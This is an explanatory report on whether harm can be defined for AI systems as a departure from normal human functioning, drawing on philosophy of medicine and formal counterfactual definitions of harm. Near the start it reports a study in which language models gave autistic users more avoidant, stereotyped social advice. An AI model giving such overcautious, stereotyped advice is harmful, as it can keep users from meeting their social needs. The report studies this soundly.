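# Can Harm Be Specified for AI as a Departure from Normal Human Functioning?

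## What does it mean to define harm as a departure from normal functioning?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system instructed to avoid harm needs some account of what harm is. One proposal, drawn from biology, is that something harms a person when it makes their body or mind work worse than is normal for human beings. A broken leg, a poisoned liver and depression would all count as harms for this reason. The proposal appeals largely because people who agree on little else in ethics tend to agree that hearts should pump and lungs should fill. The theory behind the proposal comes from philosophers of medicine, who have argued since the 1970s about whether health and disease are matters of biological fact or depend on what people value.

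Chatbots that give personal advice already run into this problem. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how language models' social advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. They collected 345,000 responses from six models, with and without the disclosure, to dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a draining day or go home. When the user disclosed autism, most of the models recommended avoidance more often, such as skipping a social event, letting a confrontation go, sticking with the familiar or staying home from a date. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old by now, so the exact pattern may have changed. Of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed, some found this kind of caution affirming, while others found it infantilizing and worried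 that it would keep vulnerable users from meeting their social needs.

If the developer now instructs the chatbot not to harm its users, it is unclear which advice would comply. Asking the users does not settle this, since they disagree. Neither does the audit, because a measured difference between two conditions does not show what harm, if any, the difference does, as Wohn and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work on bias. Under the biological proposal, the test is whether the advice makes users' minds work worse than human minds normally do, regardless of what the users want or approve of.

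The *function* of a part or process in an organism is what counts as its job, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. *Dysfunction* is failure to do that job at the normal level, and the term doesn't imply that anything bad has happened. *Disorder* here means any disease, injury or other pathological condition, bodily or mental. *Harm* does imply a judgement in ordinary speech, because to harm people is to make them worse off in some way. The *baseline* is the state they are worse off than.

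Philosophers have no agreed definition of harm that engineers could use. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), no earlier definition handles all the examples in the literature, and some authors would rather abandon the concept. Formal definitions also tend to leave the baseline open. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a framework for verifying AI systems against a model of the world, includes a definition of harm that relies on a "default utility", the expected or "normal" level of utility in the situation. Someone has to set that level, and the biological proposal is to base it on normal human functioning.

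### Biological fact or value judgement

In this debate, naturalism is the view that biological facts alone determine what counts as a dysfunction or disorder. Normativism, which some authors call constructivism, is the view that calling something a disorder always rests on a value judgement.

Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, applies a naturalist theory and a normativist theory to the same patient. Anna is forty, and one of her heart valves does not close properly, so her heart pumps less blood than it should. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory, the standard example of naturalism, compares how much her heart's pumping contributes to survival or reproduction with what is typical for women of about forty. Anna's heart falls below the statistical norm, so it is disordered on this theory. Rachel Cooper's normativist theory requires that the state is a bad thing to have, that the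 person is unlucky to have it, and that medicine could potentially treat it. Anna's valve meets all three conditions, so it is disordered on this theory too.

The theories give the same verdict on a faulty heart valve, so the choice between them hardly matters there. But only Cooper's relies on the judgement that the faulty valve is bad, which matters when people disagree about whether a condition is bad. Psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental illness until activists objected that the diagnosis was moral and not medical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, the classification changed because of lobbying on moral grounds, without any new discovery. Constructivists take this as evidence that values were driving the diagnosis all along. Naturalists reply that the psychiatrists had failed to apply their own naturalist principles,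 and that the activists made them notice.

Jerome Wakefield's harmful dysfunction analysis is one position between the two camps. It counts a condition as a disorder only if some internal mechanism cannot perform its natural function and the condition is harmful by the standards of the person's culture. Broadbent (2017), in *Health as a Secondary Property*, points out that the camps disagree about both whether facts about health are objective and whether they are free of values. These are separate questions, so a person can consistently say yes to one and no to the other. Over the last decade authors have moved towards such mixed views, but Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded*, sees hardly any progress towards consensus. A developer who hopes to borrow the medical definition of disorder will therefore have to choose among several.

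### The proposal as an argument

Laid out in steps, the case for using normal functioning as the standard of harm goes like this:

1. Biological facts fix what functioning is normal for human beings.
2. To cause a departure from normal functioning is to harm.
3. A machine can detect such departures.
4. So an instruction to avoid harm can have a target that needs no contested values.

"Departure" has to mean falling short. Unusually sharp eyesight is also a departure from the normal, and nobody with it has a complaint.

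The claim about biology needs a theory that defines dysfunction from biological facts alone. It also needs a way to choose, without relying on values, whom to compare a person with and how far below the typical level is too far. Both are open to dispute, and recent criticism has focused more on the second.

Naturalism gives less support than one might expect to the move from dysfunction to harm. Boorse treats disorder as a theoretical term that doesn't imply a disordered state is bad for anyone. Wakefield counts a dysfunction as a disorder only if it is also harmful. Since neither theory equates dysfunction with harm, the proposal needs its own premise that they are the same thing. That premise seems most plausible for bodily injury. It is much more doubtful for disability, since many disability scholars hold that an atypical body is merely different and that society causes most of the disadvantage.

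The autistic chatbot users show why the premise is also doubtful for minds. If typical sociability is the norm, a chatbot that protects normal functioning ought to nudge them towards parties and dates. But Wohn and colleagues also cite research on "masking", the effort to hide autistic traits, which can seriously damage mental health. Pushing a person towards one norm of functioning may therefore move them further from another, so someone has to decide which norm counts. How to define psychological harm as mental dysfunction at all is a separate question.

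*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) describes what detecting harm would require in a care robot. Designers would need a harm ontology, a structured catalogue of harms, hazards and vulnerabilities that the robot can consult. In the version that one member of the team is developing, computer vision identifies the objects and people in a scene, and the catalogue links properties of the objects to the vulnerabilities of the particular people present. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe has caused an inconvenience, but a cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly shopper's cane may cause a serious injury.

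Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, propose finding the entries for such catalogues by analysing verbs like "puncture", "crush" and "poison", with help from language models. These verbs are useful because each conveys both a physical mechanism and a negative evaluation. This may well be the practical way to build a catalogue, but it means that the catalogue relies on evaluations already contained in the verbs. The biological proposal would have the machine identify harm using only the mechanism and a standard of normality, so it matters whether a machine can learn that standard from data. For chatbots, it also matters what their developers decide to count as psychological harm.

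The conclusion requires only that the proposal be free of *contested* values, so a defender could admit that it rests on some value that practically everyone shares, such as the view that heart failure is bad. This makes the argument easier to defend for hearts than for social preferences.

Even if every step held, a system would still have to decide what to do about the harms it recognised. In the "Medication Dilemma", a common test case in machine ethics that was simulated in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a care robot reminds a resident to take a medicine and then detects that the resident has not taken it. The biology may be clear, but the robot must still decide whether to remind the resident again, which sets autonomy against well-being. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, found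 several tensions between values when they asked residents, staff and relatives about a robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy.

The biological proposal addresses only how to define harm, not when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself. *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), an early paper on safe software agents, already separated the question of how to formalize "harm" from the question of when to intervene. On the second question, Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot might not be responsible for harms that result from a competent adult's risky choices.

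### Where values can enter

"Is this definition value-free?" turns out to be too coarse a question. Kingma (2014), in *Naturalism about Health and Disease*, separates four levels at which naturalists and normativists can disagree:

- **Everyday use.** Lay people use "healthy" and "diseased" with approval and disapproval, and decisions about treatment always involve values. Naturalists accept this, so there is no real dispute here.
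- **The concept itself**, once one strips away the everyday associations. Naturalists say that its core is biological dysfunction. Normativists say that its core is something evaluative, such as being undesirable.
- **The way it becomes measurable**, which Kingma calls operationalization. Even if disorder is dysfunction, somebody has to spell out dysfunction precisely enough to classify actual cases. Values enter here if no value-free rule gives sensible results.
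- **The justification for measuring it that way.** A rule may contain no evaluative word at all and still be one of several possible rules, with only somebody's values to recommend it over the others.

A definition of disease can be free of value judgements as a concept but depend on them once doctors have to measure the disease. Hypertension, for example, can be defined neutrally as a dysfunction in the way the body regulates blood pressure. But blood pressure varies continuously, so doctors need a threshold to measure hypertension. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2021) takes 140 over 90 as its example and reports Cooper's observation that the cut-off shifted as clinical trials showed at what pressure treatment was beneficial. Deciding what counts as beneficial requires a value judgement, so setting the threshold does too.

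A naturalist could replace the medical threshold with a statistical one, such as the highest 5 per cent of readings among people of the same age and sex. The measurement would then be neutral too, and a computer could apply it using only a table of readings. But the table contains no reason for choosing 5 per cent over 10, or for comparing people by age and sex rather than by something else, so justifying those choices would still require value judgements. Boorse himself leaves the exact cut-off to convention.

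If values are part of the concept of disorder, a society's dislike of a condition can be enough to make it a disorder, but if they enter only through measurement or justification, there must still be a dysfunction. Amoretti and Lalumera conclude that values in measurement and justification are compatible with naturalism, and that many other scientific concepts involve values in these ways too. Thorell is stricter about measurement. In her view, if nobody can spell out dysfunction sensibly without values, then dysfunctions depend on values for their existence. Values in the justification seem harmless to her because they only direct attention to facts that exist anyway, as when physicists study elementary particles because people value the knowledge.

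This is a fair defence of medicine as a science, but it applies less well to an AI system that has to follow a rule. A physicist's reasons for studying particles don't affect the particles, but a developer's reasons for choosing a cut-off determine which users the system will treat as at risk. That choice takes effect every time the system runs, and users can't see it.

### Neutrality, coverage and workability

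The proposal has to pass three tests. It passes the *neutrality* test if it avoids contested values in the concept of harm, in how harm is measured and in the justification for measuring it that way. It passes the *coverage* test if it counts the harms that matter and no others. It passes the *workability* test if an AI system can apply it using the information that system has.

Defining harm as a departure from normal functioning can include too much or too little. A surgeon's incision damages tissue, yet Hutler and colleagues want a surgical robot to treat the incision as acceptable and an accidentally nicked artery as a harm. Their catalogue is also meant to include financial loss, damage to reputation, affronts to dignity and harm to objects of cultural significance, and a person can suffer any of these while every organ works normally. System safety engineers spent decades reducing physical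 harm to people, property and the environment, but Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure to include other harms, particularly the ways in which AI systems reinforce systemic ones. A definition limited to body and mind will miss some of what people now want it to cover. Designers can add dignity and reputation to the list, but people's values differ on these, so better coverage would make the definition less neutral.

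How workable the definition is depends heavily on the kind of system. Hospital software may have scans and blood tests to work from, but a chatbot usually has only what the user types. In the experiment by Wohn and colleagues, disclosing autism was enough to move most of the models towards advice that fits a stereotype. A chatbot that had to judge how well a particular user's mind was working would often have little more than such a disclosure to go on.

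## Why does an AI system need a baseline for harm?

Most formal definitions of harm for machines compare a person's outcome with a reference level, which the engineer has to supply. The biological proposal would use normal human functioning as that level. How much this matters depends on how far judgments of harm change with the reference level, and on whether normal functioning gives sensible judgments once an engineer puts it into the definition.

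### Harm as falling below a default

Beckers and colleagues start with an example in which a self-driving car carrying a passenger, Bob, detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert Bob and let him take over, but its built-in standard allows a driver ten seconds to react, and the collision is eight seconds away. The car instead steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. The question is whether the car harmed him, given that he would probably have been hurt much worse if it had done nothing.

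To answer this, they give each outcome a utility between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), and they add a *default utility*, *d*. An event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the person's actual outcome is below *d*.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They speak of *strict* harm if, in addition, the alternative would have left the person at least as well off as they actually are.

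Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and suppose that the default is 1. Bob ends up at 0.5, below the default. The second condition is also met, even though doing nothing would have led to 0, because Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets them hold some of the actual facts fixed while they vary the event. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car and take away the swerve, Bob is uninjured. So the swerve caused an injury rather than no injury, and the car harmed him.

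A definition of harm based only on what would have happened otherwise misses some harms. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. The heart attack made no difference to whether he ended up dead, yet it seems obvious that it harmed him.

The default could instead be set at 0.5, perhaps on the grounds that a passenger whose car meets a sudden obstacle can't expect to do better than a minor injury. Bob's 0.5 is then not below the default, so the first condition fails and the car has not harmed him, even though the crash is the same.

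Beckers and colleagues themselves keep Bob's default at "uninjured" and vary what the car could have done. The manufacturer assumes that the car could only swerve or do nothing. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt. Combining both variations gives four cases:

| | The car could only swerve or do nothing | The car could also have alerted Bob, who would have avoided the crash |
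|---|---|---|
| **Default 1 (uninjured)** | Harm, but not strict harm | Strict harm |
| **Default 0.5 (minor injury)** | No harm | No harm |

Normal human functioning would presumably set the default at 1, since an injured body works less well than human bodies normally do. That determines the row of the table but not the column, which depends on the car's options and on how well Bob drives.

Outside medicine, the default can depend on custom. If Batman doesn't tip his waiter, he harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where tips aren't expected. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia can be understood as disagreeing about the default. This is a reasonable way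 to analyse a dispute, but it is less help to someone who has to give an AI system a default value before any dispute arises.

### Harm measured against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also need a default, but theirs is an action. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action instead:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

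The expectation is taken over what might have happened under the default action, given everything known about the actual case. Here too, whether Bob is harmed depends on the default. If the default action for Bob's car is to do nothing, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0.5), which is zero. If the default is to alert Bob, and he is as good a driver as he believes, the harm is max(0, 1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

This is a mathematical version of the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To show why the comparison matters, Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it:

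- Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then recover anyway.
- Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent.

Treatments 1 and 2 both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, so an AI system that looks only at outcomes can't tell them apart. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. If the default action is "no treatment", the expected harm is zero for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2, because Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, and half of them would have recovered untreated.

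Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about *factual* objectives, which score only the situation, the action and the outcome, and leave out what would have happened otherwise. They show that if the person's utility depends on outcomes to some modest degree, then for every factual objective, some change in the environment would make that objective reward needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and would have done less harm. Retraining the system in the changed environment does not solve the problem.

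An AI system that scored only how well people's bodies and minds worked after it acted would have a factual objective, and it would be indifferent between the two treatments. So the biological proposal's standard of normal functioning can't be the whole definition of harm, at least if harm is counterfactual in the way Richens and colleagues suppose. The standard can supply a reference level, but the system also needs a causal model of what would have happened if it had acted differently.

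In 2022 Richens and colleagues tried their measure on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted to pooled data from randomised trials, to predict how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. In the model the drug's effect varies between patients, so some do worse on a dose than they would have done without it. The default action was a dose of zero. They then found the dose that maximised utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. The best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 with λ at 100. Close to the most effective dose, a little extra benefit came with a lot of extra harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the effect.

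The calculation showed that the definition can change a decision with little loss of utility. But the model counted only symptom reduction as utility, so a patient whose symptoms improved did not count as harmed even if the drug gave him a tremor. Normal functioning would be a broader standard, since a tremor is also a departure from it.

### The dispute over the right default

Under the seemingly neutral default of "no treatment", a doctor who never treats anybody never harms anybody, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm*. Since effective treatments exist, they think it more reasonable to set the default at being cured.

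They also compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment. On their analysis, Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients whom it kills, and Treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent who die after it but would have survived with Treatment 2 (20 per cent die after Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them, if the effects of the treatments are independent). So the two groups agree that Treatment 2 is more harmful but disagree about whether Treatment 1 harms anybody.

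I think Richens and colleagues have a fair answer to the point about the idle doctor.

 

On this account, a question about harm has to include a default action, which changes with the case. If clinical guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to give it, the natural comparison is with a doctor who follows the guidelines, so the neglect is harmful. If a bystander with no duty of care leaves the patient untreated, the natural comparison is with no treatment, so the bystander has failed to help but has done no harm. The account's weakness is that it also lacks a general method for choosing the default action and leaves the choice to the practitioner.

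They also have a counterexample to the rival definition, which Beckers and colleagues use. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The definition allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have worked, so the officer's inaction counts as harming the soldier, yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Holding facts fixed in this way gives the right verdict on Batman's heart attack but seems to give the wrong one here. A better default would not solve the problem, because any default that makes the shooting harmful also makes the officer's inaction harmful.

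### Normal functioning as the default

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Halpern co-authored, takes its default utility from this line of work but gives no procedure for finding its value. It also describes the default ambiguously, as the expected or "normal" level, when the two can differ. The expected level of health in a hospice, for example, is lower than the level that is normal for human beings. The biological proposal would resolve the ambiguity by using the level that is normal for human beings.

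In an appendix, Beckers and colleagues come close to the biological proposal. They remark that the default for a patient, as for all people, is to be alive and healthy. This high default need not make almost all medicine harmful, even though many treatments leave patients less than healthy. In their example, surgery can give only temporary relief from a disease, so the patient is still below the default after a successful operation. But no available alternative would have led to anything better, so the second condition for harm is not met and the surgeon has done no harm.

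The same reasoning helps with the surgical robot that Hutler and colleagues discuss, which should accept an incision but avoid nicking an artery. If the only alternative to the incision is to leave the patient ill, the operation as a whole does not make the patient worse off than going without it. Nicking an artery does make the patient worse off, because the robot could have made the same incision cleanly. The two injuries are biologically similar but differ in how they compare with the alternatives.

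Normal functioning is also a range, and *Quantifying Harm* allows for this by replacing the single default with an interval. Outcomes below the interval are candidates for harm, outcomes above it are candidates for benefit, and outcomes inside it are neither. A defender of the biological proposal could set the interval to the normal human range, so that slightly slow reflexes would not count as a harm.

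A fixed human norm for measuring harm causes problems when patients have adapted to a condition. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would cure her but has a probability *p* of killing her (a utility of 0). If the default is full health, with a utility of 1, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery causes an expected harm of *p*, so minimising harm means operating whenever *p* is below one half. But if the patient has grown used to the medicine over the years, Beckers and colleagues think that 0.5 is a reasonable default. The medicine then causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so minimising harm means keeping her on the medicine. A fixed human norm would rule out this second default, so an AI system minimising harm would recommend an operation with, say, a 40 per cent risk of death to a patient who is content as she is.

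Cases of failing to help are a bigger problem for the proposal. If the default is normal health, a patient left untreated by a bystander with no duty of care is below it, and treatment would have led to something better. Both conditions for harm hold, so the proposal implies that the bystander has harmed the patient.

The problem is most serious in a standard example from ethics that *Quantifying Harm* also discusses. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health. On that default, killing Billy for his organs harms him, and leaving him alone harms nobody. If the default is instead normal functioning, each of the five patients falls below it by dying, and each would have lived if the hospital had taken Billy's organs. Leaving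 Billy alone then harms five people and killing him harms one, so a system that minimised total harm would kill him.

A defender could add a penalty when a policy concentrates harm on a small group, as Beckers and colleagues suggest. The group could be one person, so a large enough penalty would protect Billy. A defender could also forbid some actions regardless of the totals. But these repairs draw on ideas about fairness and rights. More generally, the defaults in these examples often follow what people are entitled to expect from each other, which a theory of how hearts and livers normally work doesn't cover. For example, a waiter can expect a tip in some countries, and a patient can expect treatment from her doctor but perhaps not from a stranger.

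There is some evidence that ordinary judgements also use a shifting default. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people's choices between the same gambles depended on whether the context was high or low value, even though they knew the context didn't affect the odds. Rigoli and colleagues attributed this to a change in how people value the outcomes. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a change in the default would explain it equally well, and call for empirical and philosophical studies of what determines the default. The experiments were about money, so they don't show that people use a shifting default for health.

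### What behaviour reveals about harm

More recent work has instead used both definitions to find out what an AI system "believes" about the harm it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the system acts on an internal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. They then ask what an observer who sees only decisions and outcomes can infer about the harm the system expects from a decision, compared with a baseline decision.

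For outcomes that are simply good or bad, the expected harm is the probability that the baseline would have led to a good outcome and the actual decision leads to a bad one. Observers never see both outcomes for the same person, so they can't measure this probability directly, but they can put limits on it:

- It is at least the baseline's success rate minus the decision's success rate, or zero if that difference is negative.
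- It is at most the baseline's success rate or the decision's failure rate, whichever is smaller.

The theorem as Bellot and colleagues print it uses the decision's success rate where it should use the failure rate, which looks like a slip. Each of the two treatments succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and giving no treatment succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The limits above put the harm of either treatment between 0 and 0.2, which includes the correct values of 0 and 0.1. The printed formula would put it between 0.3 and 0.5, which includes neither.

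Even with the right formula, an observer of the outcomes could not tell which of the two treatments kills people. Bellot and colleagues derive similar limits for a causal definition of harm modelled on that of Beckers and colleagues. Both versions still need a baseline, because the observer has to specify the baseline decision and which outcomes are bad before the calculation starts. The limits also suggest that watching a system behave well is a poor way to check whether it has the intended notion of harm.

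### Catalogues of harms

Robot designers have tried the more practical approach of listing harms in a catalogue like the one Hutler and colleagues describe. The catalogue is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It would connect a wet floor to the risk of a fall, for example, and give that connection more weight for a frail person. Designers can inspect and correct each entry, which is an advantage over a single default utility.

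A catalogue still needs a baseline. To list frailty as a vulnerability, somebody must already have compared frail people with others. The baseline is then spread over many entries, where it is harder to notice. Normal functioning could give designers a common test for bodily entries. A hazard would belong in the catalogue if it can make some part of the body work less well than normal. Limits on how hard a robot may press against a person are the most developed example of such a test.

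Jebari and Greenberg fill such catalogues with verbs like "poison", which philosophers call *thick* terms because they both describe and evaluate. An act that fits the description usually merits the evaluation too, so these verbs are a sensible place to look for harms.

The mechanism and the evaluation in a word like "poison" don't always go together. Chemotherapy disrupts cells much as a poison does, but few people would say that an oncologist poisons her patients unless they were criticizing her. A machine that learned only the mechanism would flag chemotherapy as poisoning. If it also learned the evaluation, it would have learned it from how people talk, which reflects their values. A naturalist could reply that "poison" picks out a biological fact, dysfunction caused by a substance, and that speakers disapprove of it because dysfunction is usually bad for people. That may be right about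 "poison", but it is less convincing for verbs like "humiliate" or "neglect", whose descriptive part already involves what people owe each other.

### Whether harm can be specified completely

Robin Young, in a paper last revised in January 2026, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. If this is right, it counts against every approach so far, including the biological one. The argument uses two quantities from information theory, where *O* is the truth about whether something is harmful and *I* is the system's specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures how uncertain the truth is before one consults the specification. The mutual information I(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that I(*O*;*I*) is always less than H(*O*) when harm is external to the specification, so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

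For example, suppose half of all cases are harmful, so H(*O*) is one bit, and let *I* be the specification's verdict in each case. The specification provides the full bit if its verdicts are always right, but about 0.53 bits if a random tenth of them are wrong.

Information theory by itself guarantees only that I(*O*;*I*) is no greater than H(*O*). The two are related by an identity:

I(*O*;*I*) = H(*O*) − H(*O*|*I*)

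Here H(*O*|*I*) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once one knows the verdict. The strict inequality holds exactly when this remainder is above zero. But that is just another way of stating that the specification is incomplete, so the inequality can't serve as an independent reason for believing it. Everything depends on what "external" means:

- If it means that the specification doesn't fully determine what is harmful, the strict inequality follows immediately, but only because the conclusion is already in the assumption.
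- If it means that something other than the specification makes things harmful, the strict inequality doesn't follow. The rules of chess are external to any chess program in this sense, and a program can still identify checkmate without error.

A naturalist would accept that harm is external in the chess sense. On the naturalist view, facts about how organisms work determine what counts as a dysfunction, whatever a developer writes down. A specification could therefore match those facts, just as a good table of boiling points matches facts about liquids. Young's argument rules this out only if there is a separate reason to think that harm can't be fully written down, such as that people's values keep changing. The point of the biological proposal is that harm doesn't depend on values in this way.

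The naturalist's reply still leaves some uncertainty in practice. A specification can refer to normal functioning in a sentence, but a machine has to assess particular cases from limited information, and it will sometimes be wrong. Young's conclusion is therefore plausible for real systems, but because of imperfect measurement and unsettled definitions, not because information theory makes a complete specification impossible.

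### Human nature as the standard

*Alignment to What?* (2026) applies the biological idea to AI alignment in general. If people disagree about values, it is unclear whose values an AI system should follow, so the essay seeks an objective standard in biological function. This is more ambitious than using normal functioning to set a default utility, because the standard would have to guide what an AI system aims at as well as what it avoids.

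Readers objected to a functional standard on grounds of neurodiversity, the idea that differences such as autism and dyslexia are part of ordinary human variation and not defects. A naturalist can reply that autism might involve no failure of biological function, in which case the standard gives no reason to change autistic people. But this makes autistic people's standing depend on the answer to a scientific question. If some autistic trait were a dysfunction according to the best theory, the standard would count in favour of removing it, even if the people who have it live well and want to keep it. To avoid that conclusion, a defender of the standard would need to explain why a dysfunction is not always a harm, which biological function alone doesn't explain.

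The choice of default also matters for the autistic chatbot users whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed. Advice to skip drinks with coworkers may count as a harm if the default is a typical social life. It may do no harm if the developer instead sets the default at the level at which a particular user normally does well, as Beckers and colleagues did for the patient who was used to her medicine.

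## How do naturalistic theories define dysfunction?

Naturalists define normal functioning in two main ways. Boorse's biostatistical theory defines a part's function as what the part typically contributes to its owner's survival and reproduction. The selected-effects account defines it as the effect for which natural selection kept the part. The two definitions classify most hearts and lungs the same way, but they can differ when, for example, nearly everyone has the same condition, because one depends on what is typical and the other on past selection.

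### The biostatistical theory

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, describes health as normal functioning, "where the normality is statistical and the functions biological". His definition has four clauses:

1. The *reference class* is the group with which one compares a person. Its members must share a functional design, which for Boorse means that they are of the same species, sex and age group.
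2. The *normal function* of a part or process is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. *Health* is readiness: each part of the body can do all its normal jobs when the usual occasions for them arise, and at least as efficiently as is typical for the class.
4. A *disease* is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

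Boorse uses "disease" broadly enough to include gunshot wounds and drowning, because otherwise a person could be "perfectly healthy and dead". He later switched to "pathological condition" for the same idea. Both terms mean what this report calls a dysfunction.

Boorse's definition includes "readiness" because many organs work only some of the time. Someone with haemophilia who never gets cut still has a disease, because their blood couldn't clot if it had to. "At least" means that a long-distance runner's unusually strong heart still counts as normal. Boorse measures efficiency rather than output, so an overactive thyroid also does its job badly, because that job is to secrete the right amount of hormone for the body's current needs.

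Boorse adds, more tentatively, that any limitation caused by environmental agents is a disease, however common it is. Otherwise, if air pollution irritated everybody's lungs equally, nobody's lungs would be diseased, because they would all be typical.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that among women in their forties the heart at rest pumps 5.0 litres of blood a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the values follow a bell curve. Suppose also that doctors set the cut-off at the lowest 2.5 per cent, which on a bell curve lies 1.96 standard deviations below the average:

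5.0 − 1.96 × 0.6 ≈ 3.8 litres a minute

A woman whose heart pumps 3.6 litres a minute is below the cut-off, in roughly the lowest 1 per cent of her class. If litres per minute is a good measure of how efficiently a heart works, her heart is dysfunctional on Boorse's theory. The calculation doesn't depend on how she feels or what she wants to do with her life.

The "if" matters, though, because a small body needs less blood, and 3.6 litres might be enough for a small woman. And a heart that pumps 4.9 litres at rest but can't pump more when its owner climbs stairs would pass this test but still lack the readiness that health requires.

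Hausman's *Health and Functional Efficiency* (2014) defends a version of Boorse's theory that ranks levels of functioning by efficiency before using statistics. One set of capacities is more efficient than another, relative to a goal of a bodily system, if it makes the system more likely to achieve that goal. Nobody can count how many people are at each level until the levels have been ranked this way.

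### Why survival and reproduction are the goals

For Boorse, an organism has a goal when it tends to adjust its behaviour to changing conditions in ways that produce the same result. These goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds that help muscles contract, which helps the animal catch prey and so survive and breed. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make heart sounds, because only pumping typically contributes to those goals.

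More than one goal could sit at the top of the hierarchy, since the same behaviour may help the individual, the species, the genes and the balance of an ecosystem. Boorse accepts that biologists' interests partly determine which of these goals a field uses, and he chooses individual survival and reproduction because he finds them in physiology textbooks. He adds that statements about functions are value-free whichever goals one chooses, because whether a part contributes causally to a goal is an empirical question.

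Once somebody has chosen the goals, whether an organ contributes to them does seem to be an empirical matter. But so is whether a heart helps its owner win races, and nobody would define heart disease that way. Physiologists' practice is a good reason to use survival and reproduction as the goals in a theory of physiology, but a weaker reason for a developer to use them in a standard of harm.

Hausman's justification is that natural selection, not human preference, sets the highest goal of organisms. Strictly, that goal is fitness, the transmission of genes. A prairie dog that gives a warning call lowers its own chances of surviving and reproducing, but nothing is wrong with it, because the call helps relatives that carry the same genes. Hausman still treats survival and reproduction as goals in their own right, because bodies have structures that serve each.

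Survival and reproduction can conflict as goals. A female octopus stops eating while she tends her eggs, and removing her optic glands, which produce hormones, can make her feed again and live longer. Boorse's theory doesn't settle whether working optic glands are healthy for her. Hausman would often assess such a trait separately for survival and for reproduction, and accept that there may be no answer about which state is healthier overall. An AI system that has to choose between two treatments would still need to weigh one goal against the other.

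### Disease without a judgement that it is bad

Because Boorse's theory includes reproduction among the goals, it has the odd result that people who take contraceptive pills or choose to be sterilised have a disease, even though they have exactly what they wanted (Maung, 2018, *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?*).

Boorse can accept this because calling a condition a disease, in his sense, doesn't imply that it is bad for anyone. In 1977 he wrote that sterility could be a blessing to parents of large families in a world without contraception. Cowpox could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic, and short sight is an advantage if it keeps someone out of the infantry, but both are still diseases. Being short can be a serious disadvantage, and needing sleep is inconvenient, but neither is a disease. So being undesirable can't be what makes a condition a disease.

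Whether a condition is a disease is a separate question from whether to treat it. Boorse argues in *On the distinction* (1975) that people think health is essentially evaluative because they confuse disease with illness. Illness, which he defines as disease serious enough to incapacitate a person somewhat, does support judgements about treatment.

In 1997 Boorse responded to a critic's objection that if a single malfunctioning cell is enough for disease, then everybody is ill. He said that everybody does have some pathology, of which one dead cell is a trivial example, but that not everybody is ill. In the same work he said that people could build evaluative concepts of disease from the neutral one by adding criteria "to taste", such as that the disease is harmful, serious or treatable.

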